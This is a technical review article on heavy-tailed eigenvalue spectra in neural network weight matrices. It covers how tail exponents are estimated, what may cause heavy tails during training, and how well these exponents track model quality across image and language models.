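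Other researchers fix the number of eigenvalues in the tail, k, in advance. The Hill estimator then applies the same formula to the k largest eigenvalues, with the next largest as λ_min. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026), for instance, uses the top tenth of the spectrum.

An estimate of α is hard to interpret without knowing how the tail was selected, because that choice can change α greatly. In a large square matrix of pure noise, applying the formula to the top half of the Marchenko–Pastur curve gives an α of about 2.1, while applying it to the top tenth gives about 6.5. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) summarizes HT-SR as holding that a layer is optimally trained at α = 2. By that standard, using the top half would make this matrix look almost optimally trained, even though it has learned nothing.

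### Weighted alpha and the norms it competes with

The exponent describes only the tail's shape, whereas older measures of a layer describe only size. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the eigenvalues, and the squared spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue, λ_max. Researchers usually take the logarithm of such a norm in each layer and average over layers.

Martin and colleagues combine shape and size in two metrics. Weighted alpha, α̂, is the average of α · log λ_max over layers. The other metric is the average over layers of the logarithm of the α-norm, Σλᵢ^α, where α is each layer's own exponent. The two metrics are usually close because the largest eigenvalue dominates the sum when the eigenvalues are raised to the power α.

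The table treats the five eigenvalues from the worked example as a complete spectrum and uses base-10 logarithms. Multiplying W by 10 multiplies every eigenvalue by 100.

| Measure | Original matrix | W multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent α | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Log of squared Frobenius norm | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Log of squared spectral norm | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Weighted alpha | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Log of α-norm | 2.1 | 6.1 |

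Only α is unaffected by the rescaling, since it depends on ratios of eigenvalues. Dividing WᵀW by N also changes all the others, and can reverse an ordering by weighted alpha (α̂). In the 4,000 by 1,000 layer with Glorot initialization, the upper edge is at 0.0009 with the division and at 3.6 without it. With the division, the logarithm in α̂ is negative, so a larger α would make α̂ smaller. Martin and colleagues leave out the division when they compute α̂.

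Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged. The averages of the unweighted log norms also stay the same, because the two changes cancel. But weighted alpha (α̂) changes unless the two layers have the same α, so two networks that behave identically can have different values of α̂.

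### Whether the tail is a power law

The formula for α gives a number for any set of eigenvalues, including pure noise, so Clauset, Shalizi and Newman recommend two further checks. The first is to generate many artificial samples from the fitted power law and fit each one in the same way. The p-value is the share of these samples that lie further from their own fit than the real data do from theirs, so a low p-value is evidence against the power law. The second check is to compare how likely the data are under the power law and under other distributions.

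Martin and Mahoney reported only the second kind of check, comparing a power law with an exponential, a stretched exponential, a log-normal and a truncated power law, which multiplies λ^(−α) by an exponential factor so that the tail eventually falls faster. (They and others also use "truncated" for an ordinary power law that stops at λ_max.) Either the plain or the exponentially truncated power law always fit best, though the best of five candidates can still fit badly.

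Thamm and colleagues carried out both checks on eight layers, with 2,500 artificial samples for each p-value.

| Layer | α | p-value | Power law rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, second layer | 2.51 | 0.002 | yes |
| Small convolutional network, second layer | 2.14 | 0.96 | no |
| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | 2.29 | 0.0004 | yes |
| AlexNet, second | 2.25 | 0.0004 | yes |
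| AlexNet, third | 3.02 | 0.999 | no |
| VGG19, first fully connected layer | 2.27 | 0.001 | yes |
| VGG19, second | 2.19 | 0.0007 | yes |
| VGG19, third | 2.07 | 0.059 | yes, the truncated version fits better |

For AlexNet and VGG19, their exponents equal Martin and Mahoney's to two decimal places, but the two groups disagree about whether these exponents describe a power law.

The Leipzig group also checked whether the Hill estimate of the exponent stays constant along the tail, as it should if the tail follows a power law. They found no stretch where it was constant in either small network or in AlexNet's second layer. In VGG19's third layer, α was about 2 at intermediate eigenvalues and about 3 at the largest, so no single exponent describes that tail.

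The artificial samples consist of independent draws, whereas neighbouring eigenvalues repel each other and so scatter less around their density. A spectrum that followed a power law should therefore pass the test more easily than independent data would. The low p-values are thus stronger evidence against a power law than they would be for independent data, and the two high ones give it less support.

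On the other hand, all four layers with 4,096 eigenvalues failed the test, which can detect small deviations with that many points. It rejected AlexNet's first layer even though the fitted curve was never off by more than about 5 percentage points. That fit is decent for many purposes, but it is not good enough to support the stronger idea in HT-SR that heavy-tailed layers have correlations at every scale, because an exponential cut-off introduces a scale.

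In Martin and Mahoney's own results, too, the plain power law did worst where the fitted tails were heaviest. The truncated version fitted best in 10 of the 32 image-network layers they list. All ten had an α below 2.2, and only one other layer did.

Practice since then has varied. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that classify road crashes, reports α only when the p-value is above 0.1. That rule would leave only two of the eight exponents in the table above.

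### Bias from the shape of the matrix

The Marchenko–Pastur curve is narrower for a tall matrix than for a square one, and a narrower spectrum has a larger fitted α. If the tail is the top half of the spectrum, pure noise gives an α of about 2.1 for a square matrix, 3.5 for one four times as tall as it is wide, and 13 for one a hundred times as tall. Someone who treated a smaller α as a sign of better training would therefore rank these three layers far apart, although none has been trained.

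*Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* demonstrated the problem in two untrained image networks, ResNet-34 and VGG19. The Hill estimate was much higher in some layers than in others, even though none had learned anything. In the final layer, it rose as the network got wider. After training on photographs in 100 classes, the final layers of ResNet-34 and VGG16, whose weight matrices are 512 by 100, still had Hill estimates that would indicate poor training.

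The paper's remedy is to cut every matrix into overlapping blocks of one fixed shape, pool the eigenvalues from each matrix's blocks, and fit α to the pooled values. Untrained layers then get nearly identical values of α. An existing training method sets each layer's learning rate according to its α, but its designers had exempted very tall matrices because their exponents were unreliable. Including these matrices without the block method lowered VGG19's accuracy from 74.19% to 73.22%, while including them with it kept accuracy steady or improved it.

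Cutting matrices into blocks of equal shape makes layers comparable but makes the method somewhat less sensitive to weak structure. Suppose a pattern of strength θ² = 0.8 is spread evenly over the rows of the 4,000 by 1,000 matrix. The detection threshold for that matrix is 0.5, so the pattern produces a spike. In each 1,000 by 1,000 block, the pattern's strength relative to the noise is still 0.8, but the threshold for a square matrix is 1, so it produces no spike. The block size also has to be chosen. When the method was used to prune a language model, blocks of 500 by 500 generally gave worse results than blocks of 2,000 by 2,000.

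### Alpha as a descriptive index

Defenders of α can reply that it does not require a true power law. Martin and colleagues claim a power law only within a bounded range of eigenvalues, and *HTMuon* (2026), which builds a training method on HT-SR, calls α a proxy for how heavy-tailed the spectrum is between λ_min and λ_max. Thamm and colleagues would accept a version of this argument, since they call the exponent a heuristic tool for characterizing spectra but deny that it is a genuine property of the tail.

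The reply is reasonable within limits. One over the average logarithmic distance from λ_min is well defined for any spectrum and can be useful whatever the shape of the tail. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) uses Hill exponents as a fingerprint. Models fine-tuned from the same base model had similar patterns of exponents across their layers, and models with different bases did not. This use requires only that everyone compute α the same way.

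But it gives up much of HT-SR. Without a power law, there is no reason to assign a layer to a class of heavy-tailed random matrices or to infer correlations at all scales from its exponent. Values of α from tails that start at different points in the spectrum no longer estimate the same quantity. This is a problem for WeightWatcher, which picks a new λ_min for every layer. There is also no longer a theoretical reason to prefer α to other summaries of the same eigenvalues, such as λ_max divided by their average. The case for using α then depends on how well it tracks model quality, and it can fail to do so. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026), changing one component of a language model raised the share of layers with an α below 6 from 63.6% to 92.2%, but made the loss on new text 27.9% worse.

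## What produces heavy tails during training

Researchers have traced heavy-tailed weight spectra to noise in the training steps, the size of those steps, correlations in the data, the difficulty of the task, and structure that a network's design imposes on its matrices. The cause affects how α should be interpreted, because a heavy tail can come from memorized noise or from useful features.

### Noise that multiplies the weights

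Most networks learn by some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the training program picks a small random batch of examples and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error on that batch fastest. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Every batch is different, so the moves are partly random.

Consider a model with one weight w that predicts y as w·x, and suppose the program reduces the squared error on one example at a time with learning rate η. Each step is then

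w ← (1 − ηx²)·w + ηxy,

or w ← a·w + b, with a = 1 − ηx² and b = ηxy. The random example shifts the weight through b and also multiplies it through a. In most steps a lies between −1 and 1, which shrinks the weight. An example with ηx² above 2 enlarges it, and several of those in a row can make it enormous.

After many steps, the distribution of w stops changing. Suppose it has a power-law tail, so that the chance of |w| exceeding a large number t is c·t^(−μ). When |w| is large, b makes hardly any difference, and the next value exceeds t if |w| exceeds t/|a|. Averaging over a, the chance of this is c·t^(−μ)·E|a|^μ, where E stands for the average. The tail reproduces itself only if

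**E|a|^μ = 1.**

Harry Kesten proved in 1973 that recursions of this kind have power-law tails. His result requires that the factor a shrink the weight on average (the mean of log |a| must be negative) but sometimes enlarge it, and that b keep the weight from settling on a single value. If x follows a standard normal distribution, the average of a² is 1 − 2η + 3η². This equals 1 at a learning rate of η = 2/3, which gives μ = 2. A rate of about 0.38 gives μ = 4. If each step averages over two examples instead of one, a rate of 2/3 gives a μ between 3 and 4. Larger steps and smaller batches therefore make heavier tails, even when the data has no heavy tails.

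Hodgkinson and Mahoney extended this reasoning to a wide class of models and training methods in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020). If a method pulls the weights together on average but has some chance of pushing distant weights further apart, the probability that the overall size of the weights exceeds t lies between two power laws in t. More varied data and stronger weight decay should also make the tail heavier.

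*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) reports that the gradient noise in its experiments had a lighter tail than any power law. This is compatible with the multiplicative mechanism, which works with light-tailed noise, but it counts against a rival explanation in which b is already heavy-tailed.

Hodgkinson and Mahoney's theorems describe the probability distribution of the weights, and they leave the spectrum to future work as a challenging problem. Independent weights with a small enough μ would produce a heavy-tailed spectrum, as in a Lévy matrix, but the individual weights of trained networks are not heavy-tailed. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* treats this as a mismatch between theory and observation, and adds that the mechanism in its present form seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic. A similar recursion might act on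 the eigenvalues instead of the entries, but the paper listed this as an open question in 2025.

### Large steps and merging spikes

A heavy tail can form without gradient noise. In *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed this noise by using every training example at every step. They trained a "student" network with 1,500 hidden units to imitate a "teacher", a simple formula whose output depends on only one direction in a 1,000-dimensional input. The training set had 2,000 inputs made of independent random numbers, with slight noise added to the teacher's outputs.

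A single large step was enough to produce a spike, and the spike's singular vector tended to line up with the teacher's direction. This required a learning rate of about 2,000 with plain gradient descent, but only 0.1 with Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient.

The difference comes from Adam's first step. The first gradient is close to a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, and Adam replaces every entry with its sign times a constant. The signs of a rank-one matrix form another rank-one matrix, with entries of 1 and −1. For a 1,500 by 1,000 layer, the sign matrix's only nonzero singular value is √1,500,000, or about 1,225, whereas the largest singular value of the initial random weights is about 70. Even scaled down to a tenth, the sign matrix would have a singular value of about 122, well above that of the random weights.

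Later steps made the spike merge with the bulk. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.2, the spike appeared at step 1, the edge of the bulk had begun to blur by step 5, and a heavy tail was forming by step 50. These changes roughly followed the order of Martin and Mahoney's phases. The timing depended strongly on the learning rate. A heavy tail took 10 steps to form at a rate of 1, around 10,000 at 0.1, and about a million at 0.01, where the first step left no spike. Heavy tails also appeared in some layers of two standard image networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, after ten steps of Adam on all the examples, so a heavy tail can appear long before a network has finished learning.

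Kothapalli and colleagues proved when the first Adam step is large enough to produce a spike, but they observed the merging only in experiments. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (2026) proves that heavy tails emerge under full-batch Adam in an idealized Gaussian model of training. It explicitly does not claim this for arbitrary gradients.

Wang, Engel and colleagues trained the same network from the same initial weights in four ways (*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, 2022).

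| Training method | Learning rate | Test error | Final spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all examples | 5.0 | 0.364 | unchanged bulk |
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.369 | unchanged bulk |
| SGD | 22 | 0.238 | bulk and one spike |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | heavy tail |

These results fit the noise account poorly. SGD has the multiplicative noise that the account relies on, but here it produced at most a spike. Adam produced the heavy tail, although Hodgkinson and Mahoney had argued that methods like Adam can prevent heavy-tailed fluctuations. The two networks with an unchanged bulk also had higher test errors than the 0.319 of a linear approximation of the network around its initial weights.

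Wang and colleagues reject the conclusion that a heavier tail causes better performance, though the table might suggest it. Another of their networks had a heavy-tailed spectrum after SGD training but predicted worse than always guessing the average answer. In their view, performance depends on whether the eigenvectors in the tail line up with the directions that determine the answer. With a teacher that had five such directions, the top 100 eigenvectors lined up with those directions much better after Adam than after SGD or gradient descent. Kothapalli and colleagues likewise found that learning rates above 100 gave Adam-trained networks a Hill estimate below 1.8 without improving their performance on new data.

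### Tails inherited from the data

A weight matrix could also acquire a heavy tail from its inputs. Suppose a single linear layer starts with all weights at zero and is trained to learn y = Bx, where B is a fixed matrix. One step of gradient descent gives W = ηBΣ, where η is the learning rate and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much they vary in each direction. Other things being equal, a direction in which the inputs have ten times the variance gets ten times the weight, so a heavy tail in the spectrum of Σ carries over to the spectrum of W.

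If training continues until the layer fits perfectly, W equals B and Σ no longer influences it. The influence of Σ on W can therefore depend on when training stops. Deep networks are more complicated because each layer receives its inputs from layers that are also changing.

Real datasets have the necessary structure, since the covariance spectra of CIFAR-10 and of large text collections roughly follow power laws. Slides from Charles Martin's company, Calculation Consulting, show a heavy tail obtained without a neural network. The example uses latent semantic analysis, an older technique that computes the singular values of a table of words and documents, on newsgroup posts. The fitted α is 2.2, which would be normal for a layer of a trained network.

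*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* makes precise the idea that weights inherit heavy tails from correlated data. It considers matrices of the form Σ^(1/2)·M·Σ^(1/2), where M describes what the network would have learned from uncorrelated data. If Σ has a power-law tail and M has a sufficiently lighter one, the product has the same exponent as Σ. The paper uses this result to argue that data are not the only cause, since different architectures trained on the same data would then have the same exponents, and they do not. The student-teacher experiments strengthen this argument because their inputs had no correlations to inherit. They also show that changing only the training method can change the spectrum.

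### Difficult tasks and poor data

Meng and Yao (2021), in *Impact of classification difficulty on the weight matrices spectra in Deep Learning*, asked whether heavy tails depend on how hard a task is. They made artificial classification problems in which each class was a Gaussian cloud of points around its own centre. They defined the signal-to-noise ratio as the average distance between two centres divided by the clouds' standard deviation. Moving the centres apart made the task easier without changing anything else.

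They used two, five or eight classes, with 7,500 training points each, and two network designs, one deeper and narrower than the other. Every network trained for 248 epochs, or passes through the data, usually with batches of 64. They then sorted the final spectra by shape into heavy-tailed, transitional and light-tailed. They called a spectrum light-tailed if its bulk matched the Marchenko–Pastur curve.

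As the signal-to-noise ratio rose, spectra changed from heavy-tailed to transitional to light-tailed. In the second layer of the deeper network, heavy tails persisted up to a ratio of about 2 with five classes and about 2.5 with eight, so a task with more classes had to be cleaner before the heavy tail disappeared. The deeper network's narrow fourth layer, however, had a light tail even on the hardest tasks.

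Meng and Yao also devised a way to stop training early without test data. Training stops once the total gap between a layer's histogram and the fitted Marchenko–Pastur curve has exceeded a threshold for three consecutive epochs. This method detects any departure from the curve, heavy-tailed or not. The table shows results for the deeper network with eight classes, where guessing would score 12.5%.

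| Signal-to-noise ratio | Final spectrum | Test accuracy at early stop (epoch 7 or 8) | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | heavy | 25.8% | 20.2% |
| 1.4 | heavy | 32.7% | 27.0% |
| 2.1 | heavy | 49.4% | 44.8% |
| 4.2 | transitional | 88.5% | 88.3% |
| 6.4 | light | no stop | 99.1% |

The networks with heavy tails performed worst. The same problem appears within rows, where the data are the same and a defender of HT-SR could not object that α shouldn't be expected to compare performance across tasks of different difficulty. In the three hardest tasks, the networks memorized noise and finished with heavy tails. After the spectrum had departed from the random curve, their accuracy on new points fell by about five percentage points, while their accuracy on the training points kept rising towards 100%.

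The wider, shallower network was slightly more accurate at the end of training than at the early stop, even with heavy tails, so heavy tails do not always indicate overfitting either.

Meng and Yao summarize their results on real images as light tails for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and heavy tails for the harder CIFAR-10, but their detailed results are more mixed. LeNet trained on MNIST with batches of 16 had a transitional spectrum in one layer. A small AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 256 had a transitional spectrum in one layer and a light-tailed one in the next, yet it reached 75.9% accuracy. With batches of 16 or 32, the same architecture had one heavy-tailed layer and one with rank collapse, and training failed, leaving accuracy at the 10% expected from guessing.

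Batch size mattered in the artificial tasks too. On the hardest tasks, the first layer of the wider network had a heavy tail when trained with batches of 64 and a light tail with batches of 256. A difficult task therefore makes a heavy tail more likely but does not guarantee one.

The paper gives no mechanism for how SGD turns poor data into heavy tails and lists the question as future work. One plausible answer is that an easy task stops producing large gradients after a few epochs, when the weight spectrum has only about one spike per class. On a hard task, the network keeps adjusting to individual examples, which changes its weights in many more directions.

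Meng and Yao conclude that on a hard but learnable task, a heavy tail may indicate that the network has extracted complicated features, while on poor data it is a warning sign of overfitting. Someone who has only the weights cannot tell which applies.

The cleanest control would be to train the same network twice on the same photographs, using the same method, once with correct labels and once with shuffled labels, and compare the two values of α. With shuffled labels, any tail must come from memorization. Staats and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, but their results show where in the spectrum memorized examples appear, not how heavy the tail is.

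The hardest artificial tasks come close to this control. At the lowest setting for the deeper network, the centres of two classes were only about 0.07 standard deviations apart. Even the best possible classifier would be right about 51.4% of the time, so the labels were practically random, yet the second layer still had a heavy tail.

### Eigenvalues that repel each other less

In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney took a more abstract approach than following training step by step. They looked for a family of random matrices that have heavy-tailed spectra without heavy-tailed entries.

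Their model starts by treating the result of training as a random draw. Networks that fit the data well are more probable, and a penalty applies for moving away from the distribution of initial networks. A number called the temperature sets the strength of the penalty, and it falls as training goes on. The model also separates a network's final layer from its features, the numbers that the earlier layers pass to it. A square table M records how similar the features of different training examples are. For trained features, the probability of a particular M turns out to be proportional to

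(det M)^(−a) · exp(−b·tr(ΣM⁻¹)) · π(M).

Here det M is the product of M's eigenvalues, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, Σ describes correlations in the training labels, and π(M) is the probability of M before training. The constants a and b depend on the temperatures and the setup.

The next ingredient is level repulsion. If Σ has no structure, the probability of a set of N eigenvalues is roughly proportional to

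∏ λᵢ^(−a)·e^(−b/λᵢ) × ∏ |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N),

where the second product runs over all pairs. It makes close pairs improbable, and κ (kappa) sets how strongly. In a symmetric matrix with no special structure, κ equals N and every pair repels with full strength.

Structure in a matrix weakens the repulsion between its eigenvalues. For example, a matrix could consist of 1,000 blocks along the diagonal, each 10 by 10, with zeros everywhere else. Eigenvalues from different blocks don't influence each other, so fewer than one pair in a thousand repels. Spreading that repulsion evenly over all pairs gives κ ≈ 9, compared with 10,000 for an unstructured matrix of the same size. For a purely diagonal matrix, κ is zero and the eigenvalues are independent.

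A heavy tail follows from comparing the powers of λ. An eigenvalue far above all the others contributes a factor λ^(−a) of its own. Its distance from each of the others is nearly λ, so the N repulsion terms together contribute about λ^κ. The density at large λ therefore falls as λ^(−(a − κ)). In an unstructured matrix, a and κ both grow in proportion to N, and so does the difference between them. The tail becomes so steep that it turns into a sharp edge, and the Marchenko–Pastur law returns (for the inverse of M). If structure keeps κ finite, the exponent stays finite too. The authors hold fixed a ratio γ that plays the part of the aspect ratio, which ties a to κ and gives the exponent

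1 + (κ/2)(1/γ − 1).

With γ = 1/2, lowering κ from 6 to 2 lowers the exponent from 4 to 2, so more rigid structure makes a heavier tail. The resulting family of spectra is called the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur (HTMP) distribution. "High temperature" is a physics term for weak repulsion and is unrelated to the temperature of training. The argument allows a heavy-tailed spectrum in a matrix with no unusually large entries, which multiplicative noise fails to explain. Correlations in the data enter separately through Σ and can add spikes or another tail.

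For weight matrices, the model instead predicts a truncated power law. The final layer needs large weights where the features are small, so its spectrum is related to the reciprocals of the feature eigenvalues. The factor e^(−b/λ), which suppresses small feature eigenvalues, therefore becomes an exponential cut-off on large weight eigenvalues. This prediction agrees with the fits in which a truncated power law did better than a plain one, but it also means that no single exponent describes the whole tail.

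As evidence, the paper fits the HTMP distribution to one layer of a small AlexNet trained with different batch sizes. Lowering κ from infinity through 5.5 and 1.9 to 0.001 reproduces the change from a Marchenko–Pastur bulk to a heavy tail. The fits look good but are a weak test, because the authors chose κ to match the histograms. Measuring the layer's structure separately and getting the same κ would be independent evidence. The model also does not explain why a smaller batch should make a matrix more structured, and the theorem for weights covers only a network's final layer. The authors thought it premature to link κ to performance on new data, though Wilson and colleagues have since built a free-energy theory of model quality on the HTMP distribution.

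### Why the tail does not identify its cause

These explanations overlap, and a network's heavy tail may have more than one cause. A large learning rate both produces spikes and strengthens multiplicative noise. The HTMP model describes a trained matrix, so it is compatible with several training histories.

The exponent α does little to show how a heavy tail arose. The newsgroup table had an α of 2.2 with no training. Two-layer networks that Kothapalli and colleagues trained for ten steps with Adam had Hill estimates between 2 and 2.5 over the range of learning rates that worked well. The second fully connected layer of VGG19, after full training on ImageNet, has an α of 2.19. These values come from different fitting methods, so the agreement is only rough, but nobody could tell from them which matrix had which history. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence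 in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) similarly notes that a network that develops a heavy tail at step 5 and one that develops it at step 190 may finish with similar Hill estimates.

The shuffle test can narrow the possibilities. If multiplicative noise produced the tail by making individual weights heavy-tailed, the tail would survive shuffling. If the tail disappears, it could still come from large steps, inherited correlations, memorized noise or structured matrices. To choose among those, a researcher would need to retrain the network with one factor changed, or at least have its training records and some of its data. Someone with only the final weights can establish that the tail exists, but cannot infer from α whether the network learned something general or memorized its examples.

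## Evidence that tail exponents track model quality

The tail exponent α could rank models by quality even though it does not show how the tail arose. Most researchers testing this compare α, or a measure built on it, with the reported performance of trained models. A few use α to decide how to train or prune a network, then check whether the network improves.

### Published models without their data

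In a 2021 *Nature Communications* paper, Martin and colleagues made the best-known case that tail exponents track model quality. They used WeightWatcher to compute the weight spectra of hundreds of published image and language models, then compared the results with accuracies others had reported. They trained no models and used no training or test data, so the study resembles a meta-analysis.

They looked closely at four series of image classifiers. For each series and measure, they fitted a straight line relating the measure to reported performance. The table gives R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

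| Series | Models | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Smaller values of weighted alpha and of the norms went with higher accuracy throughout. The log spectral norm, which measures size and ignores the shape of the tail, tracked accuracy better than weighted alpha for VGG and DenseNet. Weighted alpha had its clearest advantage in ResNet-1K, the largest series, with 19 models. The reported rank correlations imply that it put about 9 of the 171 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with about 18 for either norm.

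The other series are too small to separate the measures, all of which ranked the five ResNets and the four DenseNets perfectly. The models in a series also differ mainly in depth, with the shallowest the least accurate and the deepest the most accurate. Counting layers would also have ranked the five ResNets perfectly, so any average that changes steadily with depth will look like a good predictor here. The number of VGG models is unclear. The table in the paper lists six but a figure lists eight, and the reported rank correlations are possible for eight models but not for six (barring ties).

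Martin and colleagues analyzed more than 400 models in a broader study, but their summary includes only 108, from 17 architectures. They included an architecture only if it had at least five models and the measures correlated positively with test error. The second condition excludes cases where the measures failed, so the summary cannot be used to estimate how often they fail. The accepted manuscript also reports a mean R² of about 3.9 for every measure, although R² cannot exceed 1.

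In ShuffleNet, SqueezeNext and wide ResNets, the log spectral norm was either unrelated to accuracy or correlated with it in the wrong direction, while the measures that include α correlated in the right direction. These cases suggest that the tail's shape provides information about accuracy that its size does not.

Comparisons between architectures are less promising. In the deepest ResNet, α stayed near 2 in most layers. It reached about 8 in some DenseNet layers, compared with about 5 in the VGG networks, although DenseNets are more accurate on ImageNet. Martin and colleagues themselves advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

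### Scale collapse

Martin and colleagues also examined two pairs of models that the norms ranked incorrectly. They attributed this to what they call scale collapse, in which the size of the weights changes greatly in some layers and hardly at all in others.

One pair consisted of ResNet20, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, before and after compression with group regularization. Compression lowered its accuracy from 91.45% to 91.02%. It also lowered the spectral norms on average, whereas they should have risen if smaller norms meant a better model.

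The average α was lower in the original, as HT-SR predicts for the better model. But the original also had two layers with an α far above 6, and the compressed version had none. Martin and colleagues took this to mean that compression had improved those two layers, so the exponents gave evidence for both versions. The accuracies also differ by only 43 of 10,000 test images, which chance could plausibly produce between two equally good networks.

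The other pair is more convincing. OpenAI's language models GPT and GPT2-small have the same architecture and number of layers, but OpenAI trained GPT2-small on more and better text. The table adds the three larger GPT2 models, so model quality improves from top to bottom.

| Model | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha | α across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.72 | 7.01 | many large values, up to 12 |
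| GPT2-small | 2.54 | 9.62 | none above 6 |
| GPT2-medium | 2.58 | 9.74 | average 3.82 |
| GPT2-large | 1.99 | 7.67 | average 3.97 |
| GPT2-xl | 1.92 | 7.17 | average 3.81 |

Weighted alpha ranks GPT, the weakest of the five models, as the best, well ahead of GPT2-small and ahead even of GPT2-xl. The unweighted exponents correctly indicate that GPT is worse than GPT2-small, since GPT has a higher average α and many more extreme values.

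The weighting causes the error. Weighted alpha multiplies each layer's α by the base-10 logarithm of its largest eigenvalue, and many of GPT's layers have unusually small spectral norms. A layer with α = 10 and a largest eigenvalue of 4 contributes about 10 × 0.6 = 6, while a layer with α = 4 and a largest eigenvalue of 100 contributes 4 × 2 = 8, so the first layer gets the better (lower) score despite its worse exponent.

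### Choosing the measure after seeing the result

Among the three larger GPT2 models, weighted alpha falls steadily as the models grow, from 9.74 to 7.17, while the average α barely changes and is highest for the middle model. Martin and colleagues conclude that weighted alpha is better for ranking well-trained models within a series, and that the unweighted average is better for telling well-trained models from poorly trained ones.

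A user can follow that advice only if they already know whether a model is well trained, which is what the measure is supposed to show. If researchers can choose between two measures after learning which model is better, one of the two will often match the known ranking. They can also adapt their explanations to the results. The larger GPT2 models had more layers with an unusually large α. Martin and colleagues called this unexpected and attributed it to the models still being too big for their training data.

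Choosing the metric by a rule fixed in advance would avoid the problem. For example, the rule could be to compare average exponents instead of weighted alpha whenever some layers have abnormally small norms. This would have given the right answer for GPT and GPT2-small, but because that case suggested the rule, it could only be tested on new models.

### A trend that reverses when groups are pooled

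A contest at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference made it possible to separate size from shape. Entrants predicted how well networks would do on new data, and the organizers released about 150 trained networks. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, divided these into groups in which every network had the same depth. Within a group, the networks differed in batch size, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and some also differed in width.

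Martin and Mahoney analyzed two sets of networks. One consisted of VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the other of networks with a different design trained on photographs of house numbers. Within every group of house-number networks, a smaller tail exponent α went with higher test accuracy. When they pooled the groups, a larger α went with higher accuracy, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

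Suppose two shallow networks have exponents of 3 and 4 and accuracies of 82% and 80%, and two deep ones have exponents of 5 and 6 and accuracies of 92% and 90%. Within each pair, the network with the smaller exponent is more accurate, but both deep networks are more accurate than the shallow ones despite having larger exponents.

The log spectral norm showed the opposite pattern. When the house-number networks were pooled across depths, smaller norms went with higher accuracy, as traditional learning theory suggests, but within groups, larger norms went with higher accuracy. The table gives averages over the groups. Supporters of each measure expect a negative rank correlation, which means that smaller values went with higher accuracy.

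| Measure | VGG-like: R² | VGG-like: rank correlation | House numbers: R² | House numbers: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average α | 0.55 | −0.41 | 0.58 | −0.63 |
| Log spectral norm | 0.50 | +0.61 | 0.19 | +0.36 |
| Weighted alpha | 0.09 | +0.11 | 0.47 | −0.53 |
| Distance from the fitted power law | 0.24 | −0.22 | 0.71 | −0.66 |

This is better evidence for α than the 2021 series, because depth cannot explain a correlation among networks of equal depth. The correlation with average α had the expected sign in all ten groups. Average α also did better than training accuracy, which requires data to compute and had an average R² of 0.22 in the VGG-like groups and 0.28 in the others. However, the strength of the correlation with α varied a lot, with R² ranging from 0.09 to 0.88 across the VGG-like groups.

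The results for weighted alpha are much worse. Martin and Mahoney argue that it succeeds on published models because it combines a measure that works across depths with one that works within them, and it did remove the reversal in the pooled house-number networks. But it was almost useless in the VGG-like groups, and in one of them it had a rank correlation of +0.70, which is strong but in the wrong direction. This may be because weighted alpha multiplies α by a term that grows with the largest eigenvalue. When accuracy rises within a group, α falls and the largest eigenvalue grows, so the product can rise or fall.

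In the house-number networks, the distance between the spectrum and its fitted power law predicted accuracy better than the exponent α did. That could support HT-SR, which holds that well-trained layers have tails close to a power law, but it gives no reason to prefer α as a measure of quality. Martin and Mahoney introduced the average α and the fit distance as quality measures after a preliminary look at the contest data, so the contest did not test measures chosen in advance.

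### Language models trained for the test

In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) ran a larger controlled comparison. They trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, varying the learning rate, width, depth and number of training examples (160,000 to 2.56 million). They compared 28 measures with each network's BLEU score, which rates a machine translation by its overlap with human translations.

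A network's test performance is different from its generalization gap, which is the difference between its performance on training data and on new data. Suppose one network has a 30% error rate on training data and 35% on new data, and another has 5% and 20%. The first has the smaller gap, but the second makes fewer errors on new data. Earlier studies often judged measures by how well they predicted the gap. In the translation networks, norms tracked the gap well but tended to rank the networks in the wrong order by BLEU score. Measures of the tail's shape did much better at ranking them by BLEU.

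In one comparison, Yang and colleagues estimated the best learning rate and depth for each of five amounts of training data. Among the networks with these settings, higher BLEU scores went with heavier tails on all six shape measures they plotted. But the comparison has only five points, one for each amount of data, so anything that changes steadily with the amount of data would also track BLEU scores. At other settings, higher BLEU scores sometimes went with lighter tails.

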